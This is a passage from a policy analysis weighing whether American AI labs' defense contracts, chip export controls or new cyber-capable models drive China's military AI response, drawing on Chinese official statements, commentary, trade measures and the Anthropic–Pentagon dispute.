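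Officials have another reason to avoid the subject. Condemning OpenAI for selling software to an army would invite questions about the Chinese companies that sell software to the PLA. Condemning the bombing of Iran carries no such risk. Official statements do tend to respond to military uses and demands rather than to the signing of contracts, but that may reflect which arguments suit Beijing as much as what it fears.

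Treating China's reactions to military use of AI as separate from its reactions to the contracts also understates the contracts' effect. The US military could use Claude in Iran only because Anthropic and Palantir had an arrangement to supply it. Beijing might ignore a contract in 2024 and react two years later to the military use it made possible.

### A milder September

By September 2026 the US military's use of AI had spread, but Beijing's statements had softened. Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026) gives Jiang's September 24 answer to another question about reports that American forces were using AI widely in their operations. He said that AI should serve people, that humans should lead its military uses, and that weapons should stay under human control and within international rules. In this account he didn't accuse Washington of anything or mention *The Terminator* again.

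At the same briefing he was much harsher about space. A reporter asked about the US Air Force secretary's confirmation that America has weapons in orbit. Jiang replied that by turning space into a battlefield, the American side would only keep intensifying an arms race there (Defense Ministry, 2026). He was clearly willing to use the phrase "arms race" and to blame Washington for one, but he did neither on AI.

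Diplomacy probably explains part of the difference. Xi and Trump were holding a summit that week, and TMTPost's *国防部介绍近期中美两军交往情况* quotes Jiang promising to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on military matters. AI was on the two governments' agenda. When a reporter asked about Washington's recent use of "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

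Defense Minister Dong Jun had already called for cooperation at the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual security conference. Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that he asked countries to consult each other on AI governance and share their experience of the risks.

The tone of official statements is a poor measure of how threatened Beijing feels. The labs' models were on more classified networks in September than in March, yet the Defense Ministry complained less. Officials can soften their language for a summit or harden it during a war they oppose for other reasons.

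The labs did draw one official reply that month, on September 14, when a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about American AI companies that describe China's AI as a threat. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, said that spreading such stories served no one's interests, according to *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益 应推动开放包容发展* (2026), on the Chinese portal china.com. This slightly supports the critics who worry more about talk of a race than about the contracts.

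### What the PLA's newspaper tells officers

PLA Daily gives a different impression from the ministries. *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, an October 2026 PLA Daily article about the direction of military intelligentization, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies start to use a technical advance, it changes how they fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' wishes. The article presents AI as today's example. *浅析AI赋能机理*, published in PLA Daily on November 3, 2026, starts from the premise that understanding how AI adds to combat power is now a key to gaining the advantage in operations.

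Both openings are consistent with the view that China's programme develops independently. In Engels's account, technology drives the change, so an army would have to adapt regardless of what its rival bought.

On April 23, 2026, PLA Daily argued that the war between the United States and Iran showed that the shift to AI in combat is unavoidable and that the PLA must make it to gain the upper hand in future wars. It advised the PLA to focus on using AI to understand what is happening on the battlefield. This account is a summary from *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢* in Taiwan's United Daily News, a newspaper with its own reasons to watch the PLA closely.

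Six weeks earlier, the Defense Ministry had cited the same war as a warning against letting AI influence decisions too much. The two positions are compatible, since Beijing objects to military AI without human control and has never proposed that armies do without AI. But a foreigner who followed only the ministry's statements would have missed the practical conclusion that the PLA should learn to do something similar.

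The April article is the best sign in these texts that American conduct might affect the pace of China's programme, as critics claim. It fits the idea that the PLA learns from American success more than it reacts to American hostility. But the link to the labs is weak. The Pentagon's AI chief credited Palantir's Maven with supporting strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A Chinese officer could draw the same lesson from that figure whether or not Maven used a language model.

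The timing of the PLA's own experiments is another reason to be cautious about the war's influence. Chieh Chung, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told United Daily News that battalions had tested command tools based on language models at the start of 2026. The PLA hoped such tools might one day act as an AI chief of staff for a commander at the front. Preparations must have begun before the strikes on Iran, so the war can't have caused the tests, though it may lead the PLA to expand them.

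### Commentators who see a threat

Chinese commentators have talked about an arms race more freely than officials have. In the January 2024 Global Times article, Zhu Keli, the founder of an economic research institute, warned that some countries might use AI to build up their military strength, which could alarm others and provoke a reaction. This is close to the standard description of a security dilemma.

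Yet Zhu also explained with some enthusiasm how a language model could sift intelligence for a commander and make training cheaper. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told the same reporters that whoever leads in AI will have the initiative on the battlefield. He imagined a war in which one side sends machines and the other still sends people. Both men saw OpenAI's change of policy as a warning and a reminder of what the technology could do for an army.

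In March 2026 Global Times published another article on the subject for foreign readers. *The worrying trend of US AI militarization* predicted a "chain reaction" in which arms control becomes harder, armies become more secretive and more countries rush to invest in military AI. It conceded that no one yet knew how much AI had contributed to the war in Iran. It asked where the world was heading if AI companies were "asked to serve geopolitical and military objectives", nearly the same phrase that Mao used that week. When state media repeat a ministry's wording like this, the two statements should count as one piece of evidence.

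The critics could cite Shi (2025), *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'*, published in China Daily. Shi Bowei teaches politics at the Communist Party's school for Zhejiang province. He describes a shift from a Pentagon that dealt with a few large contractors to a network of investors, technology firms and soldiers centred on Silicon Valley. He expects this shift to intensify arms races and lower the threshold for war, and treats Detachment 201 as a symbol of the merger of technology firms and the military.

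Shi wrote three months after four frontier labs won Pentagon awards, but he never mentions OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. His examples are Palantir, Anduril, other defense startups and older companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM. He sees the trend as a return to Silicon Valley's roots, since the Pentagon helped create the region in the 1950s. He lists American fear of China's progress in AI as one cause of the trend. He was already worried about this system, and the labs are at most a late addition to it.

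Yang (2026) interviewed two better-known scholars for the China Daily article *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*. One of them, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, said that the Pentagon's push to use AI more deeply could fuel a global arms race, and that forced militarization would blur the line between commercial and military technology. He was commenting on the US government's demands during its dispute with Anthropic, as one would expect if Beijing learns more from such a dispute than from a quietly signed contract.

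Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, gave the bluntest warning. He told a conference in Malaysia in September 2026 that Washington was "weaponising and militarising AI" and that China would never allow any country to dominate the technology. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao holds no government post that would let him commit Beijing to anything. He proposed countering with open-source AI and China's control of rare earths, neither of which requires the PLA to buy more systems.

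None of these commentators says that the PLA will do more, or move sooner, because of the labs' contracts. That claim is the third step in the critics' argument, and the one the argument most depends on. It would be surprising to see it in print, though, because governments that arm in response to a rival usually call it defense or long-planned modernization.

### Experts who see weakness and disorder

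Other Chinese writers see the same deals as a sign that the United States is in some difficulty. Dai and Li interviewed Lü Xiang, an American studies specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, for *美国“新军工”企业玩转军政商“旋转门*, a long Global Times article from April 2025. Lü called Palantir and the other new defense firms immature. He said that putting AI into command systems would need much more testing and that the technology was still far from giving anyone control of the battlefield. He was speaking almost a year before the war in Iran and may think differently now.

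In *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot*, published on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, Zhang Xinyue (2025) wrote of the companies' "government dependence" and called government demand a financial lifeline for many of them. This was wrong for OpenAI, since the whole award was only about 1% of a year's revenue. But a Chinese reader who believed it would take the contract as a sign of a struggling industry, and would have less reason to take it as a sign of a state mobilizing for war.

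In Yang's article, Jiang Tianjiao said that models like Claude lack the predictability and robustness that autonomous weapons need, which is much the same reason Amodei gave for refusing to supply them for that use. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that punishing a company for its safety rules encourages the rest of the industry to put contracts first and leaves the risks to soldiers and the public. Yang praised Anthropic's "principled stance". Five months later, an account linked to the state broadcaster accused Anthropic of covertly monitoring its users. Chinese media evidently find Anthropic useful when it is in dispute with the Pentagon, which makes their praise less meaningful.

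The most careful Chinese study of the labs' defense work is Zhang Aoran's *Drawing the Line* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan. Zhang examined the May agreements a month after the Pentagon announced them. He pointed out that having several suppliers weakens each one's power to enforce its own rules, because the Pentagon can turn to another. His main concern was accountability. After a mistaken strike, investigators would need to know which model version and data the military had used, what the model had recommended and whether a human had time to check it. Zhang wanted armed forces to keep records of all this.

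He was also more cautious than a propagandist would have been. He declined to blame AI for the missile strike on a school in Iran because the public evidence did not show that a model had caused it. He used CSET's research to write openly about the PLA's purchases of AI, and held that both countries share the risks of faster decisions and unintended escalation. He also warned that overly rigid rules could make the US military less adaptable. Only two of his 45 references are Chinese government pages. Most of the others are American or from international news agencies and organizations, which suggests that a well-informed Chinese academic learns about these contracts from much the same sources as an American one.

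These accounts don't fit either the critics' argument or their opponents' very well. An analyst who thinks the Pentagon is rushing unreliable tools into service has less reason to fear falling behind, but also less reason to think the tools would defeat an invasion. He might advise Beijing to wait and learn from American mistakes. He might just as easily worry that a faulty system will start a fight by accident, and want Chinese forces ready to react faster. Some of this writing may also flatter Chinese readers by dwelling on American failings. Zhang's does this least, but he has no stated role in PLA planning.

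### Condemnation and conduct

Beijing has punished some American suppliers of military AI. Dai and Li describe the case of Anduril. In June 2024 the Pentagon announced $360 million in arms sales to Taiwan, of which $300 million went to Anduril. China's Foreign Ministry then sanctioned six American companies, including Anduril, and some of their executives. In January 2025 the Commerce Ministry restricted exports to Anduril and added it to China's list of unreliable entities. Beijing also acted against Saronic, a maker of unmanned boats that Dai and Li connect with American plans for a war over Taiwan.

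OpenAI partnered with Anduril only a month before the January measures, but Dai and Li tie the punishment to Taiwan and mention no penalty for OpenAI. Beijing seems to punish companies for supplying weapons to Taiwan, but so far not for supplying a language model to American headquarters. This fits the other evidence that Chinese officials care more about Taiwan than about who supplies the Pentagon's software.

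OpenAI is also a poor target because it doesn't offer its services in mainland China, so a ban would do it little harm. Microsoft, which joined the classified networks in May 2026, has more to lose because it sells software in China. If Beijing penalized Microsoft and cited its Pentagon work as the reason, that would be better evidence of alarm over the contracts than any spokesperson's statement so far.

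## Whether Beijing reacts to defense contracts or to frontier models and chip controls

Chinese officials have said little about the labs' contracts with the Pentagon, but they have said and done a great deal about American limits on chip sales. Since the spring of 2026, Chinese security experts, and later officials, have also worried about what the newest American models can do to computer networks. Neither the chip limits nor the models depended on the contracts. If the chip limits and models explain most of Beijing's sense of threat, Chinese planners would feel about as threatened without the contracts.

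### The chip controls and their military purpose

On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department argued that this technology was helping the PLA modernize, for example by letting it design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons on supercomputers. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) presents that reasoning alongside the views of outside analysts, one of whom thought Washington meant to stop China from becoming an economic peer. Both readings were plausible because the same chips can be used to train chatbots and to simulate warheads.

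Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the Trump administration had stopped Nvidia from selling China one of the last AI chips it could still offer there. That July Trump allowed the sales again in return for a share of the revenue, according to an August 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. By the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, The Cipher Brief reported.

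The latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent time in foreign data centers on the best chips, which they could not import. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data center that provides companies with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington suspects that smugglers divert chips to China. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is much vaguer than the talk of warheads in 2022. It is to keep foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US security and foreign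 policy interests.

### Minerals, subsidies and chips China did not buy

China's main leverage in this dispute is its control of minerals that the electronics and arms industries need. It began using this leverage in July 2023, when it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military sensors, would require licences. The table compares some of its later responses with what happened when labs made deals with the Pentagon or its suppliers.

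| American step | Prominent Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls, October 17, 2023 | Export licences for graphite, three days later |
| Tighter chip controls, December 2, 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the next day |
| OpenAI and Anduril become partners, December 4, 2024 | None known |
| Eight companies join classified networks, May 2026 | None known |
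| Pentagon lists more Chinese firms as helping the PLA, June 2026 | Export controls on two American rare earth companies |
| Rule on remote access to chips, November 16, 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, the next day |

The three days in December 2024 offer a nearly fair comparison, because a chip rule and a lab's first partnership with a weapons maker came almost together. Beijing imposed a penalty only in response to the chip rule. But it had expected the rule for months and could have prepared its response. The rule also affected a whole Chinese industry, while the partnership was a small project between two companies.

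The measures hurt China's own exporters, who lose sales, and give foreign buyers a reason to open mines elsewhere. They can also last a long time. China tightened its limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, twice in 2025, during disputes over tariffs and American trade blacklists. It agreed to relax them in a truce that October. More than a year later, its rare earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their earlier level, CNN reported, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

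The June 2026 case shows that the Pentagon can also provoke a costly response, at least when it harms Chinese companies. According to *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, China put export controls on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth after the Pentagon added Alibaba, BYD and others to its list.

China has also spent heavily on making its own chips. Some of this spending would have happened without the chip controls, since Xi said in 2016 that dependence on others for core internet technology was China's greatest hidden danger, and the state's main chip investment fund dates from 2014. The controls probably added urgency. The fund's third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. In April 2025 Xi called for self-reliance in AI too. *U.S. Semiconductors and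 China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Beijing recently told data center operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools at home.

Beijing kept to this course even when Washington eased its chip controls. When The Cipher Brief reported on the Chinese companies cleared to buy the H200, none had received any, because Chinese officials were steering them toward domestic chips. Bresnick argues that Beijing expects the United States to cut it off again at any time, so a pause in the controls doesn't change its plans. The November 2026 rule suggests that Beijing was right to expect this.

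So far China has answered that rule only with words. The Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Beijing has a reason to wait, because the trade truce now runs to January 10, 2027 (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The lack of retaliation so far therefore does not show that Beijing cares less about this rule than about earlier ones.

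### What the costly responses measure

Giving up export income shows more concern than issuing a statement, and by that measure Beijing cares far more about chip controls than about defense contracts. But China restricts mineral exports partly to win concessions, and this has worked. Bresnick writes that the rare earth controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a softer technology policy. Beijing could hardly expect the Pentagon to cancel its contracts with AI labs in return for minerals, so it might fear the contracts and still see no point in restricting exports over them.

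Any military response to the contracts would also be harder to see than a ban on gallium exports, which a ministry announces because it wants Washington to notice. A PLA headquarters that orders planning software a year early has no reason to disclose it.

Beijing's responses to the chip controls are also mostly industrial. A subsidized chip factory may one day supply the PLA, but it is not a military AI programme, and the controls limit what such a programme can do in the meantime. According to Bresnick, Huawei will make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which together will provide less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The PLA still tries to obtain American chips through middlemen, and it uses DeepSeek's models, which the company trained on Nvidia hardware. Bresnick calls the controls a delaying tactic. They would do little to stop image recognition,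 which can often run on ordinary chips, but they could slow the training of large language models and the combining of data from many sensors.

The controls may therefore make Chinese generals want military AI more while leaving them less able to get it. If a general who would have fielded a planning model in 2030 now wants it in 2028, but a chip shortage delays it until 2031, the controls have increased hostility but slowed the race. The Pentagon's contracts with the labs don't slow the PLA in this way, because they take nothing away from it. Alarm over the contracts could thus speed up Chinese military AI more than an equal amount of alarm over the chip controls.

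### Claude Mythos and the National Security Agency

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, less than six weeks after its break with the Pentagon. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic engineers with no security training could set it to work overnight and have a working attack by morning. The company said it had not trained for some of these abilities and that they had emerged from general improvements to the model. It kept Mythos from the public but shared it with selected companies, including Apple and Microsoft, under Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems.

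Mythos was a commercial product, and the Pentagon had just excluded its maker. The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, used it anyway. Officials told the New York Times that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. It was testing American military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official said that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". NSA officials also argued that without the model they would find it far harder to repair the Pentagon's systems.

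The ban proved awkward elsewhere too. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month it told them they could wait.

A frontier model can evidently matter to the American military even when the Pentagon is trying to get rid of the company that makes it. But Anthropic controls who can use Mythos, so the NSA presumably had some arrangement with the company. The case doesn't show what would happen if a lab refused the government altogether.

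### How China responded to Mythos

The earliest Chinese reactions were about being left out of Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary from April, quotes analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China, who pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could fix theirs quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find the flaws themselves. An anonymous security researcher said half the people in his field should jump into a river, though he explained that he was exaggerating and thought Anthropic was right to let large companies prepare first. None of these commentators discussed the Pentagon at length.

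At a private meeting in Singapore that same month, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, and the staff refused. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. Chinese officials have not confirmed this.

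In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, presented two tools to rival the American model Mythos and said that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026). He said one of them had already found 3,432 flaws. Part of the work was older, although the presentation looks like a direct answer to Mythos. Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) shows that by April 360 had already claimed close to 1,000 discoveries for an AI agent announced "in recent months". Zhou also had a product to promote. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that he estimated the best Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones and said his product could help close the gap.

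Later, in August, Bloomberg's sources said that officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar models as potential offensive weapons. The officials planned no immediate action against American labs, the sources said, but were drawing up responses in case Washington punished Chinese AI companies. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen called the models signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned of serious risks to Chinese infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

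No Chinese minister seems to have singled out a lab's Pentagon contract the way Chen singled out Mythos. But Mythos was only one of Chen's many worries. The first of the six risks he listed was that AI would help hostile forces spread political rumours, and he complained about export controls in the same article.

Fear of Mythos also seems to have made Beijing more willing to talk. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that China proposed a formal channel for discussing AI before Trump's visit in May. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the New York Times that the Chinese appear more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons or missile defense, because they see a gap that may favour the United States. If he is right, an American model that alarms China can lead it to seek limits as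 well as build its own version.

### Whether contracts make the models look more dangerous

Critics of the contracts can accept all this and still argue that Beijing fears American models because it expects the American state to use them, and that the contracts confirm this expectation. Kot's thesis gives this some support. He argues that a country's technology looks more threatening when its companies answer to the state and its civilian and military industries are closely linked, because outsiders cannot tell peaceful uses from military ones. His evidence concerns American views of China. As Xi brought companies and the PLA closer together, Washington stopped trying to block only military buyers and restricted the whole country. Chinese planners may reason the same way about the United States, though Kot did not study this.

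How much a defense contract raises the threat Chinese planners perceive depends on how likely they already thought military use was. Suppose a planner measures the threat from a model as the damage it could do multiplied by the probability that the American military would use it. If a contract raises his estimate of that probability from 30% to 99%, the threat more than triples. If his estimate was already 90%, the same contract raises the threat by only a tenth, while a new model that could do twice the damage would double it.

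Beijing's response to Mythos suggests that its planners now start from a high estimate of the military threat from American AI. They saw the model as an offensive weapon even though its maker was fighting the Pentagon in court. Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that China worries about American AI companies in general because they could pass customers' data to the US government or military.

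But Chinese planners may have learned to expect this partly from earlier contracts, including the one under which Claude was reportedly used in the war with Iran. If so, the 2024 and 2025 contracts could have changed how Beijing saw every later American model. A new contract today would then add little, and ending the existing ones would not reverse the change.

### One view of China behind both policies

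Ranking the causes is harder because the belief that China is a dangerous rival leads Washington both to restrict chips and to buy AI. When that belief strengthens, Washington tends to do more of both, so a Chinese response to one can look like a response to the other. Chinese officials may not separate the two policies if they see both as part of a single effort to hold China down.

But defense contracting and chip controls have sometimes moved in opposite directions, which helps separate Beijing's reaction to one from its reaction to the other. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts to four labs and Trump let Nvidia resume sales to China. By the spring of 2026, Washington had approved H200 sales, and the Pentagon was bringing eight companies onto its classified networks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called the administration's export control policy "incoherent".

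If chip controls were the main source of Beijing's alarm, Beijing might have relaxed somewhat each time Washington loosened them. It did not obviously do so, since it kept discouraging purchases of American chips. Bresnick's explanation is that Beijing never believed the loosening would last. A critic could argue instead that the defense contracts cancelled out the reassurance, but Bresnick's explanation needs fewer assumptions and also accounts for the years of chip subsidies before any lab worked for the Pentagon.

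### The labs as advocates of chip controls

The labs have also tried to influence the controls. Anthropic has done so most openly. Its *2028* calls for tighter rules, and Amodei has repeatedly appealed for them. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan proposed keeping China shut out of American AI systems. The companies have a commercial interest in such rules because they would also hold back Chinese competitors.

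Beijing notices this advocacy. The Foreign Ministry complained on September 14 about stories of a Chinese AI threat when asked about an essay in which Amodei had urged Washington to keep its chip restrictions. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) adds that Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI", according to ChinaTalk, though many Chinese programmers still like it. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February, yet the company seems to have drawn more criticism from Chinese officials than the labs whose models replaced Claude. A company that wants to avoid provoking Beijing may therefore need to be more careful about its lobbying than about its military sales.

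Whether the labs' lobbying changed American policy is less certain. The 2022 controls came before ChatGPT, when Anthropic had no product on sale. In 2025 the administration loosened the rules despite Anthropic's objections, after Trump met Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the industry's leading opponent of the controls. The November 2026 rule followed Huang's resignation and complaints from Congress, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, attributed the rule to domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. A lab's advocacy can anger Beijing even if it has no effect on American policy, but the lab would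 share responsibility for what the controls did to the race only if its advocacy had changed that policy.

### Evidence that would rank the causes

Beijing's private requests would reveal a good deal about what it fears. It has demanded an end to the chip rules, and it reportedly approved a request for Mythos. It is not known to have asked for limits on the labs' work with the Pentagon. Governments tend to ask for what they might get, so this is only modest evidence that the contracts matter less. If Chinese negotiators in the new AI talks offered a real concession in return for keeping commercial models out of American command systems, that would suggest the contracts matter much more to Beijing than its known requests indicate.

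The effects of the two policies would also be easier to tell apart if the policies diverged for longer. If Washington eased the chip controls for several years while the labs' military work grew, and the PLA still sped up its purchases of AI, the controls would look less important. If the PLA slowed its purchases instead, the contracts would look less important.

The PLA's requests to suppliers would be better evidence than either, because they show what it wants to buy and when. If Mythos matters most, requests for tools that find and repair software flaws should have jumped after April 2026. A jump in requests for planning software after the May agreements would point to the contracts, especially if the requests named American systems. Demands that suppliers use Chinese chips would point to the export controls. Probasco and colleagues' collection ends in 2024, so someone would have to gather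 the newer requests.

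## Whether the United States now has its own civil-military fusion

Washington distrusts Chinese technology companies largely because of military-civil fusion, and Beijing could distrust American AI labs for the same reason. A Chinese planner who sees OpenAI as part of the American state would count each new version of ChatGPT as a military advance, whether or not the Pentagon had bought it.

If close cooperation between companies and the armed forces counts as civil-military fusion, the United States has had it since the Second World War. It is harder to say whether the government can make a company cooperate, and the best evidence is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

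### A strategy partly copied from the United States

Kania compared the two systems in a 2019 article for The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. She found that Chinese military researchers routinely described American practice as military-civil fusion too. Chinese colleagues often told her they were confused that Washington worried about a strategy so much like its own.

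Some of China's copying of the United States was easy to see. Chinese scholars still cited a mid-1990s report by a research office of the US Congress on combining civilian and military industry. China's top military body set up a science and technology commission that observers compared to DARPA. The commission then opened a small office in Shenzhen to acquire commercial technology quickly. Some Chinese reports called the office "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley.

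Kania thought the Chinese version was far from complete. Some of the country's leading technology companies seemed less involved in defense than their American counterparts, and companies with ambitions abroad, such as Alibaba, tended to say little about any military work. Baidu was an exception, and ran a joint laboratory on command and control with China Electronics Technology Group. Other companies may have adopted the military-civil fusion label mainly to get subsidies. Kania thought Beijing could probably take technology by force if it had to, but that doing so too readily could have harmful side effects. She and Lorand Laskai similarly argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Americans often mistook an ambition for an accomplished fact.

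China has changed since then. The procurement notices that McFaul and colleagues collected show hundreds of companies with no declared state ownership winning PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, though mostly small ones. Kania's evidence about Chinese opinion is less dated. If PLA researchers already thought the United States had civil-military fusion in 2019, when OpenAI still banned military uses, the labs' later contracts confirmed that belief rather than creating it.

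### Law, ownership, money and staff

| | Chinese AI companies | American frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | General duty to help intelligence work; mobilization law | Defense Production Act, open to challenge in court |
| State presence | Party organizations; small state stakes in some firms | No party bodies; no known federal stake |
| Military revenue | Small for most civilian suppliers | Under 1% for Anthropic, even at its contract ceiling |
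| Staff exchange | Joint laboratories with arms makers and PLA institutes | Detachment 201; company engineers inside the military |
| Refusal | Quiet avoidance; no known open refusal | Open refusal and lawsuits, then exclusion |

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and turn companies to military production in an emergency. The nearest American equivalent is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president can make companies accept government orders for national defense and fill them ahead of other work. Washington can also compel American companies to help collect foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, with supervision by a secret court.

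Under their laws, both governments can demand a good deal from companies. An American company has a much better chance of fighting a demand, because American courts do not answer to the ruling party. It is also unclear whether the Defense Production Act could force a lab to remove limits from a model. The act most clearly covers orders for products a company already sells, and a version of Claude without Anthropic's restrictions may not count as such a product.

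The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization wherever three or more members work together, including in private companies. State funds have also taken 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, and these stakes come with a say in how the businesses are run. American labs have no equivalent. But the US government has begun to buy stakes in companies it considers strategic. It took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, a month after the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in the rare earth producer MP Materials. If it did the same with a frontier lab, the difference in ownership would mostly disappear.

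Neither country's civilian AI companies depend on the military for their income. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service paper, Harris and Cho compare Anthropic's $200 million award with the company's annualized revenue, which was $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May. Spread over two years, the full award would have come to 0.7% of revenue at the February rate and 0.2% at the May rate. The 243 Chinese civilian vendors in the CSET study won an average of about $415,000 each over two years. A company that barely needs the military's money can turn it down without much harm, unless the government has some other way to hurt it.

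The American system most resembles the Chinese one in its exchange of staff. The US Army commissioned four technology leaders into its reserve unit Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI. All four serve part-time as advisers, so the unit has little direct military effect. But if American officials learned that an Alibaba executive held a PLA commission, they would probably take it as proof of civil-military fusion.

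### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history of the dispute, drawing mostly on uncontested facts. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top secret clearance. By January 2026, the company's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

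These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop uses it had prohibited.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei doubted that Claude was reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On January 9 Hegseth ordered lawful-use language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

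Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

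Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Letters dated March 3 formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

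In a letter quoted by Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), former officials including Michael Hayden, who once ran the CIA, wrote that the power to label a company a supply chain risk exists to keep out companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow". They called its use against an American firm a category error. The Pentagon was also still bargaining, and told Anthropic immediately after the announcements that the two sides were "very close".

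### Two statutes and two results

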